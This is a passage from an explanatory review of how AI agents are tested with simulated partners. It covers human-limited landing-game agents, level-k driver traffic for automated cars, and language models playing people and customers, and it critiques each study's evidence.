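Suppose one person holds a key for 500 milliseconds and another for 700, while every program in a population holds it for 600. The average gap between a person and a program is 100. The average gap between two randomly drawn people is also 100, since half the time the draw picks the same person twice, and the average gap between two programs is 0. The distance is therefore 2 × 100 − 100 − 0 = 100. The programs match the people's average, but the distance is above zero because the programs don't vary. If half the programs held the key for 500 milliseconds and half for 700, the distance would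 be zero.

The limited partners were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, and the unlimited agents were at 7.41. When the team repeatedly drew new samples of players from the same data, the limited partners were closer to the people than the unlimited agents were in 99.9 percent of cases. For comparison, the team split the 20 people into random halves many times. The halves were 1.19 apart on average, and 95 percent of the distances were between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits therefore make the partners more like people, but still distinguishable from them.

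The true gap is probably wider than the comparison with 1.19 suggests. Small samples from the same population differ more by chance than large ones, and the halves contained only ten people each. With samples of 20 and 45, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.4.

### What the limited partners leave out

The table shows averages for some of the features, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

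| Solo play | People | Limited partners | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms (80) | 280 ms (98) | 47 ms (9) |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms (171) | 353 ms (49) | 98 ms (42) |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.9 (0.2) | 1.6 (0.4) | 6.1 (3.0) |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms (132) | 131 ms (47) | 146 ms (77) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

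The limits bring the partners' side-thruster presses very close to human ones, but people vary more than three times as much as these partners in how long they hold the main engine. Chance explains little of this difference, because each person made around 50 main-engine presses, enough to measure their average hold time to within about 45 milliseconds.

The differences in score matter more for testing than the main-engine figure, because the partner never touches the main engine in the shared game. According to Simmons and colleagues, people tended to land either consistently or only rarely. A person one standard deviation below the human average scores −134, which is nearly five standard deviations below the average limited partner. A population of these limited partners therefore has hardly any who play as badly as many beginners.

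Practice probably explains much of the gap. The people had never played before, and their ten flights lasted less than a minute in total, whereas the partners had practiced for hours. The time taken to correct a tilt fits this explanation. The limited partners take at least 140 milliseconds on average to respond, yet they corrected tilts after 131, so they must often have started to react before the craft reached the angle at which the team began timing. People took more than twice as long, perhaps because they had not yet learned to anticipate. The limited partners are more like experienced players with human reflexes than like a cross-section of the public. Saving copies of them early in training, as Fictitious Co-Play does, might add some beginners.

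### Cross-play with four kinds of partner

The team trained ten main-engine agents in each of four ways: with the limited partners, with 45 partners from Fictitious Co-Play, with 45 members of a population of agents, and with a single partner that was learning at the same time. Every agent then flew with 15 partners of each kind, almost all of them new to it, for a total of 96,000 flights. The table shows the average scores, some calculated from the published averages and differences.

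| The agent practiced with | Limited test partners | The other three kinds | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203 | 267 | 251 |
| A population of agents | 193 | 271 | 252 |
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | 183 | 265 | 244 |
| One partner learning alongside it | 174 | 246 | 228 |

Every agent did worst with the limited partners. Scores also varied far more among these partners, with a standard deviation of over 100 points for every agent, compared with 7 to 29 points for the other kinds of partner.

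Simmons and colleagues emphasize that only the agents trained with limited partners improved when they met other kinds of partner, from 203 to 267 points. But limited partners are the hardest kind, so these agents were moving to easier partners, while every other agent's new partners included the hardest kind. When all the agents face the same partners, each scores between 63 and 82 points less with the limited partners than with the rest. The team concedes that the changes are not directly comparable.

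A fairer comparison used only the kinds of partner that neither agent had practiced with. Here the agents trained with limited partners beat those trained with a single partner by 27.5 points. They were 4.5 points behind those trained with a population and 4 points ahead of those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, but both of these smaller differences could be due to chance. Practicing with slow, inconsistent partners therefore did no harm, but it gave no advantage over the best alternatives.

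### Whether a harder pool is a better test

The three best types of agent are spread over 20 points with the limited partners, but are within 6 points of one another with the other kinds of partner. Most of that 20-point spread is uncertain. The lead over Fictitious Co-Play with limited partners is 20.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 43.7. Also, only one of those two types of agent had practiced with limited partners. Because the limited partners differ so much from one another, a precise comparison needs many of them. Using all 50 test partners instead of 15 would reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of partners by almost half.

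A low average may also come from very low scores with a few partners, perhaps ones no agent could land with. For example, an agent that scored 260 with twelve partners and −20 with the other three would average 204, with a standard deviation of about 110, much like the published figures. The study doesn't report the best possible score with each partner, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

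The limited partners may be difficult because they never practiced with someone else on the main engine, rather than because of their limits. They learned to fly alone with all the engines, and the team then used only their side-thruster commands. Their behavior is therefore the best they can do when flying alone, whereas the Fictitious Co-Play partners had learned in the side-thruster role. A person would soon notice that the main engine no longer responded to their commands and adjust. The team could test this explanation by using the 45 unlimited agents from the comparison with people as side-thruster partners, since they also learned alone. If these agents turned out to be almost as difficult, lack of practice in the role would be the likely cause.

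It is also unclear whether the partners vary because of their physiology. The average delay between an event and a partner's response ranges from 140 to 190 milliseconds across the population, with a standard deviation of only about 10 milliseconds, or half a frame. Eyesight varies more, but such small differences may not be enough to produce a spread of 100 points. Training runs with identical limits can also settle on different ways of flying by chance. Training a few dozen partners with the same four numbers would show how much of the variety comes from physiology.

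### Limits estimated from people

Simmons and colleagues took the ranges for their limits from the literature. Researchers who model road users have instead estimated limits from the people being modelled. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, used an experiment in which 20 people stood at a virtual road and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person saw 14 approaching cars, some of which stopped.

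The simulated pedestrian in this study judges a car's position from its angle below the horizon, so a small error in the angle becomes a large error in distance when the car is far away. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses in the statistically best way. It gains 20 points for crossing safely and loses 20 for being hit, and some versions also lose points for crossing in front of a car that is rapidly growing larger in their view. The team trained a single policy that takes the amount of visual noise and the size of this penalty as inputs, then looked for the values that best matched each person's button presses.

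The model reproduced four known patterns in how people cross the road. For example, if two cars would arrive at the same moment, people are more willing to cross in front of the faster one. Researchers had described this as a bias, but based on the model, it may be a sensible response to imperfect eyesight. The model also has an average delay of 600 milliseconds between deciding to go and moving, several times as long as the total delay in the landing task. Human reaction time depends on what people are reacting to and what they have to do, so a designer cannot look up one value that fits every task.

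The cars in that experiment ignored the pedestrian. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a pedestrian and a driver together, so each learned to respond to the other. They used 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. Because they saw each person only once, they could not estimate individual perceptual and motor limits, so they estimated the average and spread of each limit across the population. Each simulated road user has information about its own limits and the distribution of the other side's limits, but not about the limits of the particular road user it meets.

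The version with limits on both vision and movement matched the real encounters best. It also outperformed a behavioral clone, which had little data to learn from. Because each person had one encounter, the estimated spread may include momentary variation as well as lasting differences between people. Still, this study provides a spread of limits estimated from real behavior and practice in the role that the simulated person has to play, both of which the landing partners lack.

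### The planned trial with 100 people

Simmons and colleagues plan to test their agents with 100 people recruited through their university. Each person will fly 20 times alone, then 20 times with each of the four types of agent in random order, then 20 more times alone. They will play for about 20 minutes in total. Each type has ten agents, and ten people will play with each agent, so one unusually good training run cannot decide the result. The team will count its hypothesis as supported only if the agents trained with limited partners do significantly better than each of the other three types. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

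The trial could also show which simulated partners best predict human results. Averaged over all four kinds of partner, the cross-play scores of the two leading types of agent are less than a point apart, so they barely predict which type people will do better with. Scores with only the limited partners, the harder pool, predict a clear order, with agents trained on limited partners first and those trained with a single partner last. If people's scores follow that order with similar gaps, the limited partners will have predicted human results better than the average over all four kinds.

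The published plan compares average scores but does not check whether particular failures recur. The team could check by starting some of the 20 flights with each agent from positions where that agent crashed with limited partners but landed with the others.

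## Level-k drivers as test traffic for automated cars

Developers of automated cars have used level-k models as test partners. They fill a simulated road with drivers of several levels, send the test car through this traffic, and count its failures. Testing on real roads is too slow. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as reliable as cars with human drivers.

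Driving resembles a cooperative task because each driver has to predict the other. When two cars reach a gap together, one must go and the other must wait. But drivers do not share a score. Each would rather go first, and a driver who always pushes in may do well while leaving others worse off. The simulators described here score only the car under test, so they do not count the delays it causes other drivers.

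### Three levels on a highway

Li and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with up to 30 cars. Each driver sees the nearest cars ahead and behind only as close, medium or far, and as approaching, steady or moving away. The driver can keep going, speed up or slow down (gently or hard), or change lanes.

The team wrote the level-0 driver's rule by hand. This driver brakes when the car ahead gets near, brakes hard if that car is both close and approaching, and otherwise keeps its speed. It never changes lanes. A level-1 driver learns by reinforcement learning in traffic of level-0 drivers. It receives rewards for speed and for keeping its distance, and a very large penalty if another car comes too close. A level-2 driver learns the same way among level-1 drivers.

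The team had the trained drivers fall back on the level-0 rule in situations that hardly ever came up during this practice. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the simulator as a stress test because drivers of every level behave alike in the rarest situations.

The team's test traffic consisted of 10 percent level-0 drivers, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2. These shares came from a laboratory study of coordination games. This is one of the few cases where a test population directly used numbers from such experiments, but nobody had checked whether drivers have the same mix of levels.

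The team tested two controllers adapted from earlier research. The Stackelberg controller chooses its move assuming that the two cars behind will respond in the way that is worst for it. The decision-tree controller compares 49 sequences of two actions, assuming that all other cars will keep their speed and lane. Each test drive lasted 200 seconds and counted as a failure if another car entered a 6-by-2-meter box around the test car, so not every failure was a crash.

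Neither controller failed when all the other drivers were level-0, but both failed often in the mixed traffic. With 20 cars on the road, the decision-tree controller failed in 31.8 percent of drives. Many failures happened when two cars changed lanes at once. The test car pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead did the same, or it entered the middle lane from one side while another car entered from the other.

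Level-0 drivers stay in their lanes, so they could not have caused these failures, and both controllers would have passed a test that used only level-0 traffic. However, the study does not show that the drivers' reasoning exposed the problem. Cars that changed lanes at random might also have exposed it, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

They then used the mixed traffic to tune the decision-tree controller. They lengthened the zone in which it stops planning and follows the level-0 rule from 21 to 23 meters, and gave its first planned action more weight relative to its second. Failures fell from 31.8 to 27.5 percent of drives, a rate still so high that either the controller was unfit for the road or the traffic was much more dangerous than real traffic.

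Li and colleagues blame the controllers for the failures because the simulated drivers themselves rarely failed. But they measured the drivers' failure rates in the traffic each had trained in, with level-1 drivers among level-0 drivers and level-2 drivers among level-1 drivers. A driver may do much worse in traffic that mixes levels.

### Drivers who change level as they go

Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) show how large this difference can be in *Act to Reason*, which simulates a highway on-ramp where some drivers have to merge and others have to let them in. They trained drivers of levels 1 to 3 in the usual way, then trained another driver that chooses which of the three levels to follow every half second. The table shows how often each type of driver collided in 1,050 runs per condition. The mixed traffic contained drivers of levels 0 to 3.

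| Driver under test | Among drivers one level below | Among its own kind | In mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Level-switching | – | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The level-1 driver looks safe in the traffic it trained in but crashes in more than a third of runs in the mixture, mostly into the car ahead. The roads differ, so these rates do not apply to the 2016 highway. Still, 60 percent of the drivers there were level 1, and they may have caused some of the failures blamed on the controllers.

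The table also shows that the level-1 driver could have avoided most of its collisions. Among other level-1 drivers, it collides in 20.7 percent of runs, while a level-2 driver collides in 2.3 percent. The level-2 driver is trained to do as well as possible in that traffic, so its rate is an estimate of the best any driver could do there. In mixed traffic, the level-switching driver collides in 1.5 percent of runs, which shows that the level-1 driver could have avoided nearly all of its collisions there. Li and colleagues had no such benchmark for their 31.8 percent.

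Köprülü and Yıldız conclude that switching levels makes the drivers more realistic, because people adapt to traffic and the switching drivers collide less. The switching driver collides less partly because it had trained in mixed traffic and the others had not. It chooses a level from what it observes at that moment and keeps no memory of how a particular car has behaved, so it cannot learn that the driver beside it is impatient.

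A lower collision rate is also weak evidence of realism when the rate is still so high. Each run covers about 300 meters of road, so a rate of 1.2 percent means about one collision every 25 kilometers. The United States averages about one crash every 800,000 kilometers. Merging in heavy traffic is riskier than average driving, but surely not 30,000 times riskier. A tester could use such traffic to find failures, but not to estimate how often they would happen on a real road.

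### Intersections without signals

At an intersection without traffic lights, drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the highway simulator to four-way crossings, T-junctions and roundabouts. Each simulated driver plans four quarter-second steps ahead, choosing among six actions at each step, and replans after every step.

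A level-0 driver plans as if all other cars were standing still, so it drives aggressively. A level-1 driver expects others to drive this way and yields. A level-2 driver expects others to yield, so it goes ahead. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-1 driver usually lets the other go first. But several level-1 drivers may all wait for one another, and several level-2 drivers may collide.

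Calculating a level-2 driver's move requires calculating everyone else's level-1 move first, which is too slow for thousands of simulations. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the planner. With simple imitation, the network made small errors that led it into unfamiliar positions, and in one example it failed to steer around the central island of a roundabout. The team fixed this by letting the network drive, running the planner on each position it reached, and adding the cases where their actions differed to the training data. The final network chose the same action as the planner in 97.8 percent of new cases. This correction method requires a planner that can be run on any position, so it can't be used with recordings of people, who can't be asked what they would have done in other positions.

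The team tested two controllers on a simulated road network based on part of Los Angeles. The adaptive controller treats every other driver as level 1 or level 2, infers which from the driver's moves, and plans accordingly. The rule-based controller follows a fixed path. If a car on a crossing path comes within 14 meters, the controller chooses the acceleration that keeps the two cars farthest apart. Otherwise, it goes as fast as it can. The other cars were all level 1, all level 2, or an even mix. For each condition, the team ran 2,000 simulations of up to five minutes.

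The adaptive controller had the fewest collisions and deadlocks among level-1 drivers and the most among level-2 drivers, with mixed traffic in between. In one deadlock, it and a level-1 driver each waited for the other at the entrance to a roundabout. As traffic grew denser, the rule-based controller's collisions first increased, then decreased because it yielded so often that it hardly moved. Its deadlocks kept increasing. In one collision, it stopped inside a roundabout for a car even though it had room to pass in front. A level-2 driver on its left expected it to continue and drove into it.

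Tian and colleagues found that the adaptive controller did better overall, and they credit its more sophisticated method. But the test also favored the controller, because it is designed for level 1 and level 2 drivers, and the test traffic contained only those. Real drivers may be neither, so the comparison has the same flaw as testing an Overcooked agent with partners generated by the same method as its training partners.

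The simulator was more informative about the rule-based controller, which makes no assumptions about levels. To find a better yielding distance than 14 meters, the team gave each run a penalty:

- 10 for a collision;
- 5 for a deadlock;
- 1 / (average speed + 0.1) for getting through, with speed in meters per second.

| Yielding distance | Level-1 traffic | Level-2 or mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
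| 6 to 7.5 m | good | poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 m | worst | worst |
| 11.5 to 13 m | good | good |
| above 13 m | too many deadlocks | too many deadlocks |

Tian and colleagues recommend 11.5 to 13 meters, where the result hardly depends on the traffic. A tester who had used only level-1 drivers might have chosen 7 meters and put an aggressive car on the road. This is the clearest benefit of using several levels in any of these studies. At 7 meters, the car does well among level-1 drivers because they all give way to it and, without a common score, the penalty leaves out the time they lose.

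In all these simulators, the researchers chose the level-0 rule by hand, and at an intersection this choice determines which levels are cautious and which are aggressive. If Tian and colleagues had started from a driver who waits whenever another car is near, level 1 would have been aggressive and level 2 cautious. An even mix of the two would still have contained both kinds of driver, but traffic made up only of level-1 drivers would have been aggressive instead of cautious.

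To check realism, the team reproduced two recorded encounters at a T-junction and compared average speeds in the simulator with those in 56 recorded scenes. The simulated cars were slower, partly because the team had capped their speed at 5 meters per second, but speed changed with the number of cars in a similar way in the simulator and the recordings. Two encounters and a comparison of average speeds are not enough to show that people yield when level-1 drivers do.

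### Level-k drivers and recorded drivers

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, made a much larger comparison. They trained drivers of levels 1 to 3 on a simulated five-lane highway, again starting from a handwritten level-0 rule, but their rule also speeds up when the road ahead is clear. They compared these drivers with recordings of 2,168 drivers on US-101 and 1,835 on I-80, two California highways.

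For each driver, they listed the situations that occurred several times in the recording and counted how often the driver took each action. They then compared these frequencies with the model's probabilities using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |*H*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)|

Here *H*(*x*) is the model's total probability for all actions up to *x* in a fixed order, and *S*(*x*) is the driver's total frequency for the same actions. If a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, the test rejects the model for that situation. Otherwise, Albaba and Yildiz count the situation as matched.

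The table shows the average share of a driver's situations that the models matched, not the share of drivers matched. One version of the model used exact distances and speeds, and the other used distances and speeds grouped into three bins each. The last column is for a driver who chooses every action with equal probability.

| Recording | Minimum occurrences | Exact version | Binned version | Random choice |
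|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 77% | 40% | 34% |
| US-101 | 5 | 73% | 35% | about 20% |
| I-80 | 3 | 72% | 46% | 15% |
| I-80 | 5 | 64% | 42% | 6% |

The exact version did far better than random choice on both highways. The I-80 result is stronger evidence because the researchers had used the US-101 recordings to set the model's bins and actions. On US-101, the binned version was only 6 points better than random choice with a minimum of three occurrences. The 2016 simulator also gave its drivers binned observations, which covered fewer of the surrounding cars.

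The percentages overstate how well the models predict people, because a match only means the test found no clear difference. Suppose the model gives a driver an even chance of braking or keeping speed, and the driver keeps speed all five times. Under that model, five identical choices would occur 6.25 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent threshold, so the situation counts as matched. With only three occurrences, the test can hardly reject such a model. This is also why random choice matched a third of the situations on US-101.

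Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, allowed drivers to have fractional levels, such as 1.3, by fitting a smooth curve through the action probabilities of levels 0 to 3. With binned observations, this raised the matched share on US-101 from 35 to 80 percent. Most of the levels they found were below 1.75, and the most common were between 1.1 and 1.5.

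This improvement is little evidence that the method can predict drivers' choices, because the researchers chose the best-fitting level separately for each situation, using the same choices they then counted as matched. The same driver could be assigned level 0.2 when a car approached from behind and level 1.4 when it fell back. To simulate such a driver in a test, a designer would need to know the driver's level in the next situation, which the method does not provide. Comparing the two halves of each driver's recording would show whether drivers have stable levels.

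Standard level-k models did less well in a test on data from real intersections. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) studied 1,678 recorded encounters between turning cars and oncoming traffic in Canada and Germany. Quantal level-k, with settings from earlier work on automated driving, matched 18 to 44 percent of encounters, depending on the location, turn direction and amount of noise.

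The researchers suspected that the simple level-0 driver was the problem, so they replaced it with one that has two styles. The accommodating style waits if waiting meets the driver's own safety standard, and otherwise goes. The other style goes if going meets that standard, and otherwise waits. A level-1 driver who infers the other driver's safety standard and responds to it matched 51 to 65 percent of encounters, while the accommodating level-0 driver on its own matched 82 to 92 percent.

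In these recordings, a rule with no reasoning about the other driver described people's behavior better than models that include such reasoning. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A quantal level-k model had to give the observed behavior a probability of at least one half, while the accommodating model only had to allow that behavior under some preference for safety. Most turning drivers also give way to oncoming traffic, so a rule that favors waiting will usually be right. The remaining 8 to 18 percent of encounters matter more for a stress test, because a driver who turns across oncoming traffic is more likely to cause a crash. A population of only accommodating drivers would match most recordings but leave these drivers out.

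### Traffic learned from recordings

The main alternative to level-k traffic is traffic simulated by neural networks trained on large collections of recorded driving. Since 2023, the driverless-taxi company Waymo has run a contest for such simulators, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each entry is given about one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the recorded outcome is, judging by those 32 versions. It covers speed, acceleration, distances to other road users, collisions, and whether cars stay on the road.

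The contest is a stricter test than the one Albaba and Yildiz used. They compared single choices in situations that people had reached, whereas the simulated drivers in the contest have to continue from their own moves. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) has a network practice this during training, while steering it back toward the recording. A network with 7 million parameters trained this way beat one with 102 million from the same family. But the contest measures fit over eight seconds of ordinary traffic, so it does not show how the simulated drivers would respond to an automated car that behaves unlike anyone in the recordings.

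Human data may be less necessary in driving than in Hanabi. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained drivers only in self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. Their policy beat earlier ones on three driving benchmarks and also looked realistic when they compared it with human driving. One likely reason is that lanes, road rules and the danger of crashing already settle much of what drivers would otherwise have to agree on. That leaves less room for private conventions than in a card game, though drivers still have to work out who yields at an unmarked crossing.

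None of the level-k studies compares its drivers with a network trained on recordings. Albaba and Yildiz used random choice as their baseline because other models would have needed the same set of actions, and Sarkar and colleagues compared only models built from rules and game theory. The zebra-crossing study by Wang, Dogar and Markkula comes closest to a direct comparison, but its clone was trained on far less data than the networks in the Waymo contest.

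A useful comparison would test the same automated car in both kinds of traffic and collect the failures from each. Researchers could then check the recordings to see how often real drivers behave in the ways that caused those failures. For example, they could count how often two drivers on US-101 start moving into the same gap at once. If this happens regularly, the lane-change failures that Li and colleagues found deserve attention, even though their simulated traffic was far too dangerous overall.

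## Language models asked to play as people

The simulated hunters, cooks, card players and drivers described so far all choose from a fixed list of actions, and most also need a numerical score to pursue. But many cooperative tasks now take place in words. A customer who asks an AI agent to exchange a pair of shoes can write anything, so no payoff table covers the conversation and nobody has a level-0 rule for it. A language model can write the customer's side of the conversation without either, using the tester's description of the person and what they want. This has made language models a common source of test partners, especially for agents that deal with customers.

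A prompt can make a model's answers match human data for the wrong reason. Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* gives the example of people who can share $20 with a stranger and give away between $6 and $9. A model told to pick random numbers from 6 to 9 would reproduce these gifts. Testing the prompt on a held-back half of the data would not expose the mistake, since those gifts also lie between $6 and $9. But the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might also give $6 to $9 out of $20, and it could still choose a sensible amount to give out of $5.

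### Levels of reasoning written as prompts

Manning and Horton therefore take their prompts from a theory of behavior, fit them to one game, and check them in different games before relying on them. Their main example combines language models with the level-k model. In the game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. In Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment, 62 percent of 108 students asked for 17 or 18.

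GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, asked for 19 in 87 percent of 1,000 games when it had no further instructions. Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts. Most of them told the model to vary between certain levels of reasoning, and one told it to pick randomly among the lower numbers. They ran each prompt 100 times and looked for the mixture that came closest to the students' choices:

minimize distance(*P*, Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ), where every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ᵢ = 1.

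Here *P* is the distribution of the students' requests, *P*ᵢ is the distribution that prompt *i* produces, and *w*ᵢ is the share of simulated players who get that prompt. In the best mixture, 47 percent of players got a prompt telling them to vary between levels 1 and 3, 34 percent got one telling them to vary between levels 0 and 5, and 11 percent got the random prompt.

The next table shows how far the simulated choices were from the students', measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*a*) × log(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)), where *P* is the students' distribution and *Q* is the simulated one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when simulated players seldom make a choice that people often make.

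| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Level-k mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Every request below 20 pays 17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Asking for 20 also earns the bonus against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Prompts without a relevant theory failed this check. When the candidates were historical figures, the fitting procedure assigned Julius Caesar to 89 percent of the players, and the result hardly improved on plain GPT-4o. A set of ten prompts, each telling the model to ask for a particular number, matched the original data perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants.

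Manning and Horton next recruited 1,000 people. The 955 who passed a validation check each played one of four new games with the numbers 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The level-k mixture, with its weights unchanged, reduced the divergence by 53 to 73 percent compared with plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did.

### A sample from 883,320 games

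For a broader test, the researchers varied six features of the rules to define 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random. In some games both players could earn the bonus together, and in others only one could. The analysis covers 4,249 people who each played one game, about three per game. Averaged over the games, the level-k mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.48 against the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, 1.38 against Nash equilibrium and 1.22 against random guessing.

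The last ratio is the smallest, so plain GPT-4o, the hierarchy and Nash equilibrium all predicted these choices worse than random guessing did, and beating them was not very difficult. The hierarchy was also at a disadvantage because its τ of 1.5 is about twice Wright and Leyton-Brown's later estimate. Manning and Horton did not test the noisy hierarchy that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend. Its advantage over chance in laboratory games was about as large as the mixture's here, although the games are too different for a close comparison. The experiment is good evidence that level-k prompts make a language model more realistic, but it is still unknown whether they also beat the best laboratory models.

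The results also give a rough measure of coverage. Manning and Horton simulated 100 players per game, and in 14 percent of games at least one person made a choice that none of the simulated players had made. With about three people per game, that is at least one human choice in twenty, a large gap for a test that looks for rare behavior.

Most of the simulated players also have no fixed level, because they are prompted to vary it. Each real person played only once, so the data cannot show whether people vary in the same way or keep to one level. A designer who wants partners with lasting habits would have to give each one a narrower prompt and check its play against that of people who play several games.

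### Cooperation in 121 two-player games

Models can sometimes match average human behavior without being given a description of a person. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona chose whether to cooperate or defect. Players earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned between 0 and 10 points and the defector between 5 and 15, depending on the game. Varying these two payoffs produced 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

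Three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, played every game 20 times. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference from people's cooperation rate in each game.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | – |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 |
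| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 |

Llama played most like people. Qwen followed textbook game theory much more closely, and Mistral cooperated far more often than people did, mainly in games where defecting against a cooperative partner could not earn more than cooperating.

Llama's result depended on how the team prompted it and filtered its answers. When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after the team told Llama to reason in steps and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. The team had also revised the instructions repeatedly to remove misunderstandings, and it chose Llama for the main analysis because Llama matched people best. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows what a tuned procedure can achieve on familiar data. The team simulated another 320 games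 and registered its predictions in advance, but people have not yet played those games.

An average cooperation rate also doesn't show what mix of people produced it. The original researchers sorted their participants into five groups. The largest, at 30 percent, cooperated only if a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector. Another 17 percent always cooperated. The Llama players all had the same prompt and carried nothing over from one game to the next, so they could match the average rate without any of them always cooperating.

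### Simulated people who are too alike

Other studies confirm that language models' responses vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* calls this pattern an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 reproduced the peaks that the 2025 paper reports for people, at 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that simulated responses varied 20 to 300 times less than human ones. The main effect sizes still correlated at 0.915 with those in human data, so a simulation can get an average effect right and leave out nearly all the unusual people.

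The same problem appears when players meet repeatedly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared people with language models in a repeated social dilemma on a network. People differed widely in how often they cooperated, while the simulated populations often varied less. People also followed different rules after cooperating than after defecting, and the models only partly reproduced these rules. The study mixed in players who acted at random, and suggests that a realistic population may need this randomness.

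One explanation for the narrow spread is that a model with a single prompt amounts to a single participant. Mei, Xie and colleagues make this point in *AI Behavioral Science*, using data from 68,779 people who played classroom games. Different prompts produce a wider spread. When the prompt describes a generous person, the model gives away about 70 percent of a sum of money, compared with 50 percent for a fair-minded person and 30 percent for an assertive one.

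A model can also be too expert. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) gave two larger models 15 positions from a stag hunt on a grid and asked which animal to pursue. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with game-theory experts at about 0.6, while thirty ordinary participants agreed with the experts at only 0.07. The researchers present the models' agreement with experts as support for using them as human proxies, but it is a warning for using them as test partners, because most users are not experts. Adding a line that the player was risk-averse or risk-seeking shifted the models' choices. Another ten people played with a scripted partner to provide paths across the grid for comparison, but nobody played with a language model.

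A designer can search for a program that writes varied personas instead of writing them one at a time. *Persona Generators* (2026) does this by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the program and keeps the better versions. The resulting programs beat existing methods on six measures of diversity, including in contexts not used in the search, and produced rare combinations of traits that ordinary prompts seldom yield. These combinations are useful for finding failures, but as with the hand-varied cooks in Overcooked, the set does not show how common each type is among real people. Personas with different descriptions may also behave alike in conversation.

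### Simulated customers and real ones

The most direct evidence on test partners comes from customer service. Tau-bench is a widely used set of tasks in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or return an order. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions, and an automatic check compares the company's final database with the correct one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8 percent. The messages suggest why:

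| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply all the details at once, so the agent rarely had to ask for a missing order number. They were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

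The team combined these and other comparisons into a score from 0 to 100 for likeness to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not consistently more like people, so newer models may not solve the problem on their own. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt describing the known differences moved some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

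The automatic check is a doubtful measure of success, and making the simulated customer more realistic would not fix that. The people who played the customer said that 70.6 percent of the conversations the check marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

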